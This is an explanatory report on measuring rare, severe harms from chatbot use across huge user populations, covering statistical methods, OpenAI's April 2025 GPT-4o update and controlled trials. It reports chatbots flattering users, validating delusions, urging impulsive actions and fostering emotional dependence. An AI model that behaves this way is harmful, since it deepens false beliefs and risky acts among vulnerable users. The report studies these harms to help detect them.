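# Detecting rare harmful effects of AI use across very large user populations

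## What counts as a rare harm, and why the number of users matters

A chatbot is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, that answers messages in fluent language. Most people who use chatbots are not visibly harmed. A few have lost touch with reality or hurt themselves during or after long conversations with one. Nobody yet knows how many people this has happened to, or how many of them would have become ill or hurt themselves anyway.

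Tail harms are severe harms that affect a very small share of users. The name comes from statistics, where the few extreme cases in a population lie in the thin "tails" at the ends of a curve. These harms are hard to measure because one that affects one user in 10,000 will probably not appear in a study of 1,000 people, and it barely changes the average across all users. Among a billion users, though, it affects 100,000 people.

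### Extreme beliefs and harmful acts

Some of the reported cases involve extreme beliefs, such as delusions (fixed false beliefs that evidence does not shift), conspiracy beliefs, or a conviction of having a special mission. In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) describes a father of three who became convinced that he had discovered a major threat to Canadian national security, and an otherwise stable man who decided that ChatGPT was sentient and started cutting off members of his family. Doctors cited in Fox News' *Can AI chatbots trigger psychosis in vulnerable people?* report more delusions than hallucinations, often about special insight, hidden truths or the person's own significance. Psychiatrists in the same article describe a loop in which the person states a belief, the chatbot accepts it, and repetition strengthens it. Sycophancy,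 a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, would reinforce this loop. "AI-associated delusions" is a more careful term than "AI psychosis", which the press often uses. It means delusions that arise or worsen in connection with chatbot use, with no claim about the cause.

Other cases concern acts such as self-harm, violence, and ruinous decisions about money or family. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. A 76-year-old retiree set out for New York City to visit one of Meta's AI personas and never returned home.

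Beliefs and acts overlap, as the retiree's journey suggests, but a person can hold a wild belief without acting on it, or come to harm without having a delusion. The difference matters for detection because a belief leaves no trace until the person voices it to a chatbot, a relative, an interviewer or a doctor, and someone must then judge whether it is eccentric or delusional. Acts more often leave a record, such as a death certificate or a hospital admission, though the record may not mention a chatbot.

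Harmful acts may be rarer than distorted beliefs. Futurism's *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens* reports that researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto searched almost 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found "reality distortion" in about one in 1,300 and "action distortion" in about one in 6,000. Both figures count conversations in which an automated tool identified a potential for harm from the text. The researchers did not confirm what anyone went on to believe or do.

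### The arithmetic of scale

The expected number of people harmed is the number of users multiplied by the share who are harmed. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. A harm that affected one in 10,000 of them would reach 120,000 people. This rate is only an illustration, and the user count is OpenAI's own figure.

If a harm affects a fixed share of users, the number of cases rises as the service grows. According to *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 100 million in 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025. A harm affecting one in 10,000 of them would have reached 10,000 people in 2023 and over 80,000 in October 2025. Clinics and newspapers could therefore have seen about eight times as many cases without the chatbot becoming any more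 dangerous to the individual user.

The user count is a little uncertain. The Information reported on 28 July 2026 that ChatGPT had just under one billion weekly users, but Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) reports that Altman said two months later that 1.2 billion people use it every week. On the lower figure, one in 10,000 is about 100,000 people. Uncertainty about the share of users harmed matters far more, because one in 1,000 of 1.2 billion users is 1.2 million people, while one in a million is 1,200.

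Collections of cases cannot narrow that range by themselves. The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that gathers accounts and chat logs from people who have been through a delusional spiral, had almost 450 stories from 31 countries when Mills Rodrigo wrote. The project would have heard from fewer than one in 250 cases if the true number were 120,000, and from more than a third if it were 1,200. The collection fits either total, because people choose whether to send in a story and nobody knows how many chose not to.

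### Measures of effect, frequency and accuracy

The examples in this table all concern one invented chatbot service with a million users.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | The mean difference in an outcome between people who had an exposure and comparable people who did not | Users average 70.5 on a 100-point well-being scale and comparable non-users 70.0, so the average effect is +0.5 points |
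| Tail harm | A severe harm that befalls a very small share of users | 100 of the million users lose their jobs over a delusion that grew in their chats |
| Prevalence | The share of a population that has a condition at a given time or in a given period | 500 users have a delusion on 1 March: 0.05% |
| Incidence | The number of new cases per person per unit of time | 2,000 users develop a delusion in the course of a year: about 2 per 1,000 people per year |
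| Base rate | How common a condition or event is before any test or exposure is considered | Among similar people who have never used a chatbot, 0.04% have a delusion on 1 March |
| Sensitivity | The share of true cases that a test or classifier flags | A classifier flags 450 of the 500 users with a delusion: 90% |
| Specificity | The share of non-cases that a test or classifier correctly leaves unflagged | It leaves 989,505 of the other 999,500 users unflagged: 99% |
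| Positive predictive value | The share of flagged items that are true cases | It flags 10,445 users in all, of whom 450 are true cases: 4.3% |

A classifier is a program, here usually a language model with written instructions, that sorts messages or conversations into categories.

Sometimes a count of cases is enough to justify action. *Measures of Disease Frequency*, a textbook chapter from Oregon State University, gives the example of six students who caught meningococcal meningitis in one academic year. The expected number was zero, so the count alone justified a vaccination order. But delusions and suicides occur every year in any large population, so a count of them among chatbot users means little without the base rate for comparison.

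Prevalence and incidence are easy to mix up, and they answer different needs. Prevalence counts everyone who has the condition now, whether it began yesterday or ten years ago, and so it depends on how long the condition lasts as well as on how often it starts. As a rule of thumb:

prevalence ≈ incidence × average duration

In the table, 2 new cases per 1,000 people per year, lasting a quarter of a year on average, give a prevalence of 0.5 per 1,000, or 0.05 percent. A doubling of prevalence could therefore mean twice as many new delusions, or the same number lasting twice as long. Oregon State University recommends prevalence for planning services and incidence for studying causes. Researchers who study new cases start with people who do not yet have the condition, so they can check that the exposure came first. With existing cases, they often cannot tell which came first, so they cannot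 rule out reverse causation, in which an emerging illness leads a person to use chatbots heavily.

Positive predictive value causes the most trouble when a condition is rare. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the formula:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

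False alarms are the second term in the denominator. When almost everybody is a non-case, even a small error rate among non-cases produces more flags than there are true cases. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* gives the example of a test with 90 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity. If half the population has the condition, 82 percent of positive results are right, but that falls to 19 percent if only 5 percent of the population has it. If the same test were used for a condition that affects one person in 10,000, about one positive result in 2,200 would be right.

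A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. Monaghan and colleagues use a measure for prostate cancer that, at one cut-off, caught 98 percent of significant cancers and correctly cleared 16 percent of the men without one. A higher cut-off cleared 57 percent of those men but caught only 72 percent of the cancers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the same trade-off in the company's monitoring, which has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations.

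### Messages, conversations, users and people

A rate also depends on what the researcher counts. Suppose the same million people use the invented service every week for a year. In a typical week, they and the chatbot exchange 50 million messages in 5 million conversations. Reviewers who read everything and make no mistakes find signs of a delusion in 5,000 messages, which come from 1,000 conversations involving 500 people. Over the year, people who show signs do so in 13 different weeks on average, so the weekly counts of people add up to 26,000 (52 × 500) but include only 2,000 different people.

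| Unit of counting | With signs | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 5,000 | 50,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Conversation | 1,000 | 5,000,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| User in a week | 500 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Person in a year | 2,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 |

All four rates are correct, but the highest is twenty times the lowest. A company that wanted to reassure the public could quote the top row, and a critic could quote the bottom one.

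A weekly rate of harm doesn't determine the yearly rate, because the same people may be affected in more than one week. If the same 500 users are affected every week, the yearly rate is still one in 2,000. If a different 500 are affected each week, the yearly total is 26,000 people, or about one in 38. Using the weekly figure as the yearly one therefore assumes the best case, while multiplying it by 52 assumes the worst. Finding the actual yearly rate requires linking each person's data across weeks.

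It is easy to make this kind of mistake with published figures. OpenAI estimated possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of weekly users but 0.01 percent of messages, a sevenfold gap within one data set. The Claude researchers' figure of one conversation in 1,300, or 0.077 percent, is not comparable to OpenAI's 0.07 percent, even though the numbers are close, because it is a share of conversations rather than weekly users and the two teams looked for different signs.

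Very heavy users distort some ways of counting more than others. Mills Rodrigo mentions two preprints on nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people who had gone through AI-associated delusions. That is about 21,000 messages each, which an average user of the invented service would need eight years to exchange. Counting messages gives such a person far more weight than an average user, while counting conversations can give them too little, because months of obsession in a single long thread count as one conversation.

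Engineers can use per-message rates to see how often a model must handle a dangerous situation. The natural way to measure how many people a harm reaches is to count the people affected over a stated period, as public-health agencies do for disease.

### Distress, harm and help

Even a perfect count of people with signs of a delusion would not show how the chatbot affected them. Public discussion tends to conflate the number of users in distress, the number whose condition AI made worse, and the number it helped.

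Distress is the easiest to count, and it occurs with or without chatbots. OpenAI describes mental health symptoms as "universally present in human societies", so any service with enough users will have some in crisis. The company's weekly estimates are counts of distress, whatever its cause, and would be well above zero even if ChatGPT had never affected anyone's mind.

Judging whether AI made a person worse requires comparing what happened to them with what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe both. Suppose that 150 of the 2,000 users of the invented service who showed signs of a delusion during the year would have stayed well had the service never existed. Suppose also that 50 other users stayed well only because the chatbot talked them out of a growing suspicion or sent them to a doctor. Without the service, 1,900 people would have shown signs (2,000 − 150 + 50). Even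 a perfect comparison of the worlds with and without the service would show only the net difference of 100, not the 150 people made ill or the 50 spared. It would also miss people who would have been ill in either case but whom the chatbot made much worse.

Nobody yet knows those numbers for real users. Doctors in the Fox News report say that chatbots may reinforce distorted beliefs in people already at risk, but stress that this does not mean chatbots cause psychosis. Mills Rodrigo notes anecdotal evidence of delusions in people with no earlier mental health condition. If better data confirmed this, it would suggest that chatbots play a larger role.

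There is also evidence that chatbots help people, though much of it comes from settings more controlled than everyday use. Psychiatric News' *AI Induced Psychosis*, an audio summary of a special report, mentions lower self-reported distress among users and some success in flagging suicide risk. It also describes a chatbot that gently questioned people about their conspiracy beliefs and weakened those beliefs somewhat. The same kind of product may therefore weaken false beliefs in some people and strengthen them in others.

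### Sources of evidence

In a trial, researchers randomly assign people to use a chatbot or not, so they can attribute a difference between the groups to the chatbot, but a trial of ordinary size will contain few or no rare harms. Conversation logs record what both sides wrote across millions of exchanges, but not what happens after the person closes the window. Surveys can reach users of every product, as well as non-users, but they depend on what people notice about themselves and are willing to admit. Health records add a clinician's judgement, as in the review at one large medical centre described in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026). However, they cover only people who reached care, and they show a link to AI only if someone recorded the chatbot use.

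## How an average can hide a harmed minority

A trial's headline result is usually an average effect. This is a sensible way to judge whether a product does good overall, but it is poorly suited to detecting severe harm to a few people, because they barely affect the mean and small gains among everyone else can offset their losses.

### Dilution

Researchers often express effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their mean, and on a bell-shaped curve about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of it. Suppose that a chatbot worsens the outcome of a share p of its users by d standard deviations and does nothing to the rest. The size of the change in the mean is then

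change in mean = p × d

Suppose a harm affects one user in 1,000 (p = 0.1 percent) and lowers that person's score by three standard deviations (d = 3), enough to move someone from the middle of the population to roughly the bottom one in 740. The mean falls by 0.001 × 3 = 0.003 standard deviations. On a 100-point well-being scale with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 15, an affected user who started at the mean drops from 70 to 25, and the average across all users drops from 70 to 69.955.

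How large a trial would it take to see that? For a two-arm trial, in which one group uses the chatbot and the other does not, a standard approximation gives

people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (difference in means)²

with the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. A difference of 0.003 requires about 1.75 million people per arm.

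Because the formula squares the difference, detecting a harm ten times rarer takes a trial a hundred times larger, or about 175 million people per arm. A trial with 1,000 people per arm has 80 percent power only for differences of about 0.125 standard deviations or more. A three-standard-deviation harm would have to affect one participant in 24 to shift the mean that much.

The trial with 1.75 million people per arm would include about 1,750 people whose scores had collapsed, but their effect on the mean would be barely detectable. Methods that compare the lowest scores in each arm need far fewer participants to detect the harm.

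### Cancellation

Dilution describes the case where the chatbot leaves everybody else unchanged, but many people use chatbots because they find them helpful. Suppose that in every 1,000 users, one person still loses 45 points while the other 999 each gain a tenth of a point. Each gain is too small for anyone to notice, but together they add up to 99.9 points, so the average rises by about 0.05 points instead of falling.

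In a mean, one fall of 45 points cancels out 450 gains of a tenth of a point. Anyone who takes "no negative effect on average" to mean "safe" has accepted that trade-off, which some people would defend and others would not. In *How should we investigate variation*, Johannes, Masur and colleagues (2024) criticize much research on individual differences in media effects, but they agree that an average effect of zero can hide real harm as well as real benefit if effects vary widely around it, because the positive and negative ones cancel.

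### Why nobody can simply count the people harmed

Nobody can observe how each user would have fared without the chatbot, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. We therefore can't simply replace the mean with a count of the users whom the chatbot made worse off. Even a randomised trial shows only how the group as a whole would have fared without it, not which of its members would have been fine.

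*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives an example from the tests that online companies run on their users. Half of the users shown the old design click on something, and so do half of those shown the new one. The data would be the same whether the change affected nobody or turned every clicker into a non-clicker and every non-clicker into a clicker.

The data do set limits, however. Suppose that 12 percent of people have a bad outcome without AI and 10 percent have one with it, an average improvement of two percentage points. The table shows two populations that would produce this result.

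| Type of person | If AI harms nobody | If AI harms as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Fine with or without AI | 88% | 78% |
| Bad outcome with or without AI | 10% | 0% |
| Helped: bad outcome only without AI | 2% | 12% |
| Harmed: bad outcome only with AI | 0% | 10% |

In both columns 12 percent do badly without AI (the second and third rows) and 10 percent do badly with it (the second and fourth). The share harmed could be anything from 0 to 10 percent. In terms of bad outcomes, the general limits are:

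smallest possible share harmed = bad rate with AI − bad rate without AI, or 0 if that is negative

largest possible share harmed = bad rate with AI, or 1 − bad rate without AI, whichever is smaller

AI harms a person if they have a bad outcome with it but would have done well without it. Since 10 percent of people have a bad outcome with AI and 88 percent would have done well without it, the share harmed can be at most 10 percent, the smaller of the two groups.

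Kallus proves that these limits are sharp, meaning that they can't be tightened using the two rates alone, even with unlimited data. In general, the exact share can be known only in special cases, where people with the same recorded characteristics all have the same outcome in at least one of the two conditions. The limits also assume that the people with and without AI are comparable, as they are in a randomised trial.

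For rare outcomes, the range can look reassuringly narrow. The invented service described earlier had a million users and 2,000 cases in a year, compared with the 1,900 there would have been without it. The formulas give a range of 100 to 2,000 for the number of people it made ill (the true figure was 150). The upper limit is only 0.2 percent of users, but for a service with 1.2 billion users, 0.2 percent is 2.4 million people.

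Information about people from before they start using AI can narrow the possible range for the share harmed. Suppose a fifth of the people in the 10-and-12-percent example have a history of mental illness, and AI raises the rate of bad outcomes from 20 to 30 percent in this group but lowers it from 10 to 5 percent in everyone else. The overall rates are still 12 percent without AI and 10 percent with it. But AI must have harmed at least 10 percent of the vulnerable fifth, which is 2 percent of everyone, so the possible range shrinks from 0–10 percent to 2–10 percent.

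Kallus found something similar in data from a French experiment on help for unemployed people, where success meant finding work within six months. Moving everybody from privately run to publicly run counselling would have slightly improved the average. The lower limit on the share harmed was zero until the calculation included background information, which raised it above zero even after allowance for sampling error. The change would therefore have prevented some people from finding work within six months when they otherwise would have. The calculation could not identify who they were. Kallus suggests looking first among the kinds of people for whom the estimated average effect is zero or negative, and warns that the result applies only to the population studied and the outcome measured.

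### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Measuring the wrong outcome can be worse than measuring a diluted one, as OpenAI discovered when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described in more detail how the update had passed OpenAI's checks.

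In part of the training, OpenAI has the model write responses, scores them with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company initially assessed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, so rewarding responses that users liked probably made the model more sycophantic.

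Before launch, OpenAI tested the new model with questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests required for launch tracked sycophancy, even though its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

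OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the existing one. It looked at aggregate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new model.

OpenAI has experienced staff chat with each new model before launch, in what it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that this model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI launched the model despite these vague concerns, because its numbers were favourable and the users who had tried it liked it. The company later called this "the wrong call".

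The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

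OpenAI does not report how many people the update harmed, if any, so the episode does not prove that it harmed a small minority of users, but it does show how a company can miss such harm. A thumbs-up only records that a user liked an answer. Someone who is starting to believe that he has a special mission will probably like being told that he is right, and his thumbs-up then raises the average. A larger A/B test would have measured approval more precisely, but it still would not have measured users' welfare.

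The company caught this problem quickly because the change was noticeable in ordinary conversations. If the model had changed only in very long conversations with a few vulnerable people, three days of general feedback might not have revealed the problem.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its evaluations and A/B tests, publish known limitations with each update, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback. Letting a tester's unease stop a launch is probably the most useful of these changes for catching rare harms, but testers can react only to the conversations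 they think of having. Long-term satisfaction is likely a better guide to welfare than a click, but its average can still hide a small group of harmed users.

### Precedents from social media

Most large studies find that the average association between social media use and well-being is close to zero, but researchers have argued for years about whether that average hides a harmed minority. In response, a group in Amsterdam surveyed the same adolescents several times a day so that it could estimate a separate effect for each one.

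*The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (Beyens, Pouwels et al., 2020) collected 2,155 reports from adolescents over a week. After passively browsing social media, 46 percent of the adolescents felt better, 44 percent felt no different and 10 percent felt worse. A larger study, *Social media use and adolescents' self-esteem* (Valkenburg et al., 2021), followed 387 adolescents for three weeks. Social media use had little or no effect on self-esteem for 88 percent of them, a positive effect for 4 percent and a negative effect for 8 percent.

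Estimates for single people are shaky, so the share of teenagers with a negative estimate is not a reliable count of those harmed. *Investigating Heterogeneity in (Social) Media Effects* (Valkenburg, Beyens and Keijsers, 2024) describes results on browsing and well-being in which the average effect was zero and 20 percent of adolescents had a negative effect, but the effect was statistically significant in only 5 percent. If browsing affected nobody, separate tests at the usual significance level would still find a negative effect in about 2.5 percent of adolescents by chance, and a positive effect in another 2.5 percent. The method used does not test each person entirely separately, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests caution about the 20 percent.

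Vuorre, Johannes and Przybylski (2025), in *Three objections to a novel paradigm in social media effects research*, reanalyzed the 2020 data from 63 adolescents. Using a 95 percent standard of certainty, they could establish a noticeable effect of passive use for only one adolescent, and it was positive. The results for the other 62 were inconclusive, so they don't show that passive use had no effect.

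The same critics then estimated the share of the wider adolescent population with a negative association, and got a larger number than the original study. In their model, the average association was 0.17 points on a seven-point happiness scale, and individual associations varied around it with a standard deviation of 0.42. If individual associations follow a bell curve, 22.8 percent of adolescents (uncertainty range 8.3 to 38.6 percent) fall below −0.14 points, the smallest change the critics thought people would notice. Much of this result depends on the assumed bell curve, because one with so much spread would place some adolescents below that threshold even if no real adolescents were there.

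More recent work by the Amsterdam group suggests that those affected may not be a minority. In *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (2026), Amber van der Wal, Ine Beyens and colleagues analysed 44,211 daily diaries that 479 adolescents kept over 100 days. For about 60 percent of the adolescents, heavier social media use went with worse results on at least two of three measures (well-being, self-esteem and friendship closeness) and better results on none. As Bernard (2026) points out in *Researchers Embrace Complexity in Social Media and Teen Mental Health*, the study is descriptive, so a bad day may have led to more scrolling rather than the reverse.

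These studies show that people can have quite different experiences when the average effect is near zero, but they do not establish that researchers can reliably identify those who are worse off, even when the proposed group is 10 or 20 percent of the sample and each person supplies dozens of reports.

Exposure to misinformation is a clearer case of concentration, because researchers can count what people see. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1 percent of Twitter users accounted for 80 percent of exposures to links from dubious websites around the 2016 US election. The overall average therefore described neither group, since the 1 percent averaged 80 times that figure and everyone else averaged about a fifth of it. On YouTube, 6.3 percent of users accounted for 79.8 percent of exposure to extremist channels in the second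 half of 2020.

Budak and colleagues conclude that popular claims about mass exposure are wrong and that platforms should be accountable for what happens in the tails of the distribution, where consumption and the risk of real-world harm are highest. But high exposure doesn't establish that the material caused harm. People in the tails mostly had strong motives to seek it out, and many already held extreme views, so reverse causation is a serious possibility. The same possibility applies to somebody who spends months discussing one theory with a chatbot, since they may have believed it before they started.

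### What a null average does rule out

A null result still limits how common and how large a hidden harm can be. Suppose a trial with about 3,000 people per arm finds an average effect of exactly zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations. If the chatbot helps nobody, the share of users harmed multiplied by their average harm in standard deviations can be at most about 0.05. A harm of one standard deviation could then affect at most about 5 percent of users, and a harm of three standard deviations at most about 1.7 percent.

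Benefits to other people loosen these limits only somewhat. If a chatbot lowered the scores of a tenth of its users by three standard deviations, the other nine-tenths would each have to gain about a third of a standard deviation to bring the average back to zero. On the 100-point scale, that is five points for almost everybody, a remarkable benefit that should be easy to find. Anyone who claims that benefits offset a harm this large should be able to show who gained.

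A good null result is strong evidence against a severe harm to a large part of the population, but it provides very little evidence about a harm to one user in 10,000. Even under the one-in-60 limit, 20 million of 1.2 billion users could be harmed.

The more serious objection is that someone who believes in a hidden harmed minority can keep believing in it whatever a study finds. They can say that benefits cancelled the harms if the average is zero, or that researchers checked the wrong subgroup if a subgroup looks fine. Johannes and colleagues make a related complaint about social media research. People differ in almost every respect that psychologists measure, so a researcher who sets out to show that effects vary can hardly fail, and the conclusion becomes circular. They want researchers to state in advance how large an effect must be to matter, and then compare the estimated spread of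 effects with that threshold. Valkenburg and colleagues reply that their statistical model can separate real variation from noise, and that they did register a threshold beforehand in their later studies. Both sides agree that a claim about variation needs a threshold.

A claim about chatbots can also be made specific enough to test. "Some vulnerable people may be affected" is so vague that no result could contradict it. A testable claim would be "Within a year, chatbot use adds at least one new delusion for every 10,000 users." Suppose that 2 in 1,000 comparable non-users develop a delusion in a year. Ten million non-users would then have about 20,000 cases, and if the claim is true, ten million users would have at least 21,000. Chance would typically move the difference between the groups by only about 200, so finding 20,000 cases in both would be strong evidence against the claim. Its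 defenders could still argue that chatbots had prevented 1,000 delusions while causing another 1,000, but they would need evidence of the prevented cases.

If the heaviest users were no more ill than light users, that would also be evidence against a harmed minority, perhaps stronger evidence than it first appears. Reverse causation, in which illness leads to heavier use, should by itself make heavy users look worse. If they didn't, it would be hard to maintain that heavy use was making many of them ill. The main alternative explanation would be that the sickest people had stopped using the product or dropped out of the study.

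Researchers can also check whether apparent individual harms repeat. If some people really get worse when they use a chatbot more, those who show the pattern in the first month of a study should tend to show it again in the second. If different people show it in the second month, the first month's pattern was probably noise. This check works for lasting sensitivities, such as a tendency towards low mood after long sessions. It is much less useful for a single psychotic episode or a suicide, where researchers have to rely on counts.

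## What controlled trials of chatbot use have shown

Several randomised trials have measured the average effects of chatbots on people's feelings, beliefs and decisions. Some chatbots made people more attached to the chatbot or more certain they were right, while others led people away from their first inclinations. The trials had at most a few thousand participants each and lasted from one conversation to four weeks, so a severe harm that affects one user in 10,000 would probably not have occurred in any of them.

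### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 981 adults in the United States from a trial run jointly by MIT and OpenAI. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and a type of conversation (a daily personal prompt, a daily non-personal prompt or any topic the participant liked), which made nine groups of about 109 people.

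Surveys measured four outcomes: loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4), socialising with other people (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages other parts of life (1 to 5). By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible explanations.

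The differences between the groups were small. After adjustment for time spent, people who used voice were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people who used text, and 0.07 to 0.11 points less dependent. People who had personal conversations were 0.03 points lonelier than those who had open-ended ones, but 0.06 points less dependent. Loneliness scores had a standard deviation of 0.77 at the start, so a difference of 0.03 points is about 0.04 standard deviations. The adjustment complicates the comparison between voice and text because the assigned mode affected how long people used the chatbot. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, and users of the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes.

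Time spent was a more consistent predictor of bad outcomes. Each additional standard deviation of daily use went with 0.03 points more loneliness, 0.05 points less socialising, 0.10 points more dependence and 0.04 points more problematic use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) split the same participants into tenths by total time and found statistically significant falls in socialising and rises in dependence among the heaviest users. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, so reverse causation could explain these associations.

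Participants' initial state predicted their final state far better than any condition the researchers assigned. The statistical model predicted that a participant who began one point lonelier than another would be 0.88 points lonelier four weeks later. The gap may have shrunk only because unusually high scores are partly due to chance and tend to be lower when measured again.

Some results suggest that the same chatbot affects people differently depending on their earlier chatbot use and how dependent they are early on. Among participants with high early dependence, those with the engaging voice ended up less dependent than those with text. Among participants who already had signs of problematic use, non-personal conversations were associated with more problematic use. People who had previously used companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or partners, finished 0.12 points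 more dependent than others. Fang and colleagues treat the analyses of personal characteristics as exploratory. Dependence and problematic use were first measured at the end of the first week, so the baseline would have missed any changes in the first few days.

These results reveal little about the most extreme users, because the trial had hardly any. The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 27.65 minutes. According to Phang and colleagues, most participants mainly aimed to meet the daily minimum. The researchers watched for extreme use and saw none. Participants exchanged a little over 300,000 messages, or roughly 300 each. Researchers have also studied the chat logs of 19 people with AI-associated delusions, who averaged about 21,000 messages each. That is about 70 times as many, though over periods that could be much longer than a month.

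The trial's final results also leave out 1,558 (61 percent) of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The researchers excluded anyone who missed the daily task for three days in a row within a week, averaged fewer than ten messages per session or returned a survey more than 72 hours late. These rules are sensible for a study of ordinary use, and most of those who dropped out had probably just lost interest, but the rules would also have excluded someone who went into hospital or became too absorbed in a delusion to fill in surveys. The published results are mainly group means and regression coefficients for those who remained, and even the comparison that divides them into tenths averages about 98 people in each group.

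### Chatbots tuned to seek a relationship

A British trial retained many more of its participants and varied the chatbot's behaviour more precisely. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults to match the census on age, gender and race. Participants talked for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks with a version of Llama 3.1, an openly available Meta model.

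The researchers changed the model's behaviour with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal calculations as it produced text. Adding the vector made the chatbot joke, express emotions and claim personal experiences, while subtracting it made the chatbot formal and distant. They used five strengths, from −1 to +1, where 0 was the unmodified model. A written instruction can produce similar behaviour, but the vector was much harder to override than an instruction, which a user can often undo by asking the chatbot to act differently.

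The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional and personal matters or UK policy, and gave half of them a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. They measured attachment every week on scales from 0 to 100. Chatbots steered towards relationships increased sadness about the end of the week's conversations by 6.0 points and the feeling of being understood by 10.3 points, compared with chatbots steered away from relationships. They also increased participants' intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.8 points.

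Most of these effects were strongest at a setting of +0.5, possibly because the chatbot was too effusive for most people at +1. Kirk and colleagues also used a language model to score 100 chatbots on the same behaviour, and the median 2025 release scored about +0.28. Commercial chatbots were therefore already fairly close to the setting that produced the most attachment.

People's enjoyment moved in the opposite direction. After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging, but by the twentieth the lead had fallen to four points. Yet they grew sadder over the month when each week's conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as people wanting the chatbots more while liking them less, a pattern familiar from research on addiction. The rise in sadness came mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access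 altogether, which is a simpler explanation for part of it.

The trial found no average effect of relationship-seeking on emotional health, a combined score based mainly on well-being, depression and anxiety (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations). As in the earlier example, this result could still hide a severe harm to about one person in 60. People who discussed emotional matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy (0.06 standard deviations). Neither comparison included people who didn't use a chatbot. The closest group was a separate sample of 1,506 people who had one session and then no contact with the study's AI for a month. Compared with that group, people who had emotional conversations for a month showed no detectable difference in emotional health, and people who had policy conversations for a month had slightly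 better emotional health. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

Unlike in the American trial, the researchers in this one published a breakdown of individual trajectories. They estimated whether each participant's liking for the chatbot and end-of-week sadness were rising or falling.

| Liking for the chatbot | Sadness when conversations end | Share of participants |
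|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | 45.2% |
| Falling | Falling | 18.1% |
| Rising | Falling | 13.8% |
| Falling | Rising | 23.0% |

Kirk and colleagues describe the last row as showing signals of dependency formation. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person shows this pattern. For a relationship-seeking chatbot used for emotional conversations, compared with a relationship-avoiding one used for policy, the figure is one in 11. Epidemiologists call this the number needed to harm, which is simply

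number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with the exposure − risk without it)

A figure of 23 therefore means a difference of about 4 percentage points, and a figure of 11 means about 9.

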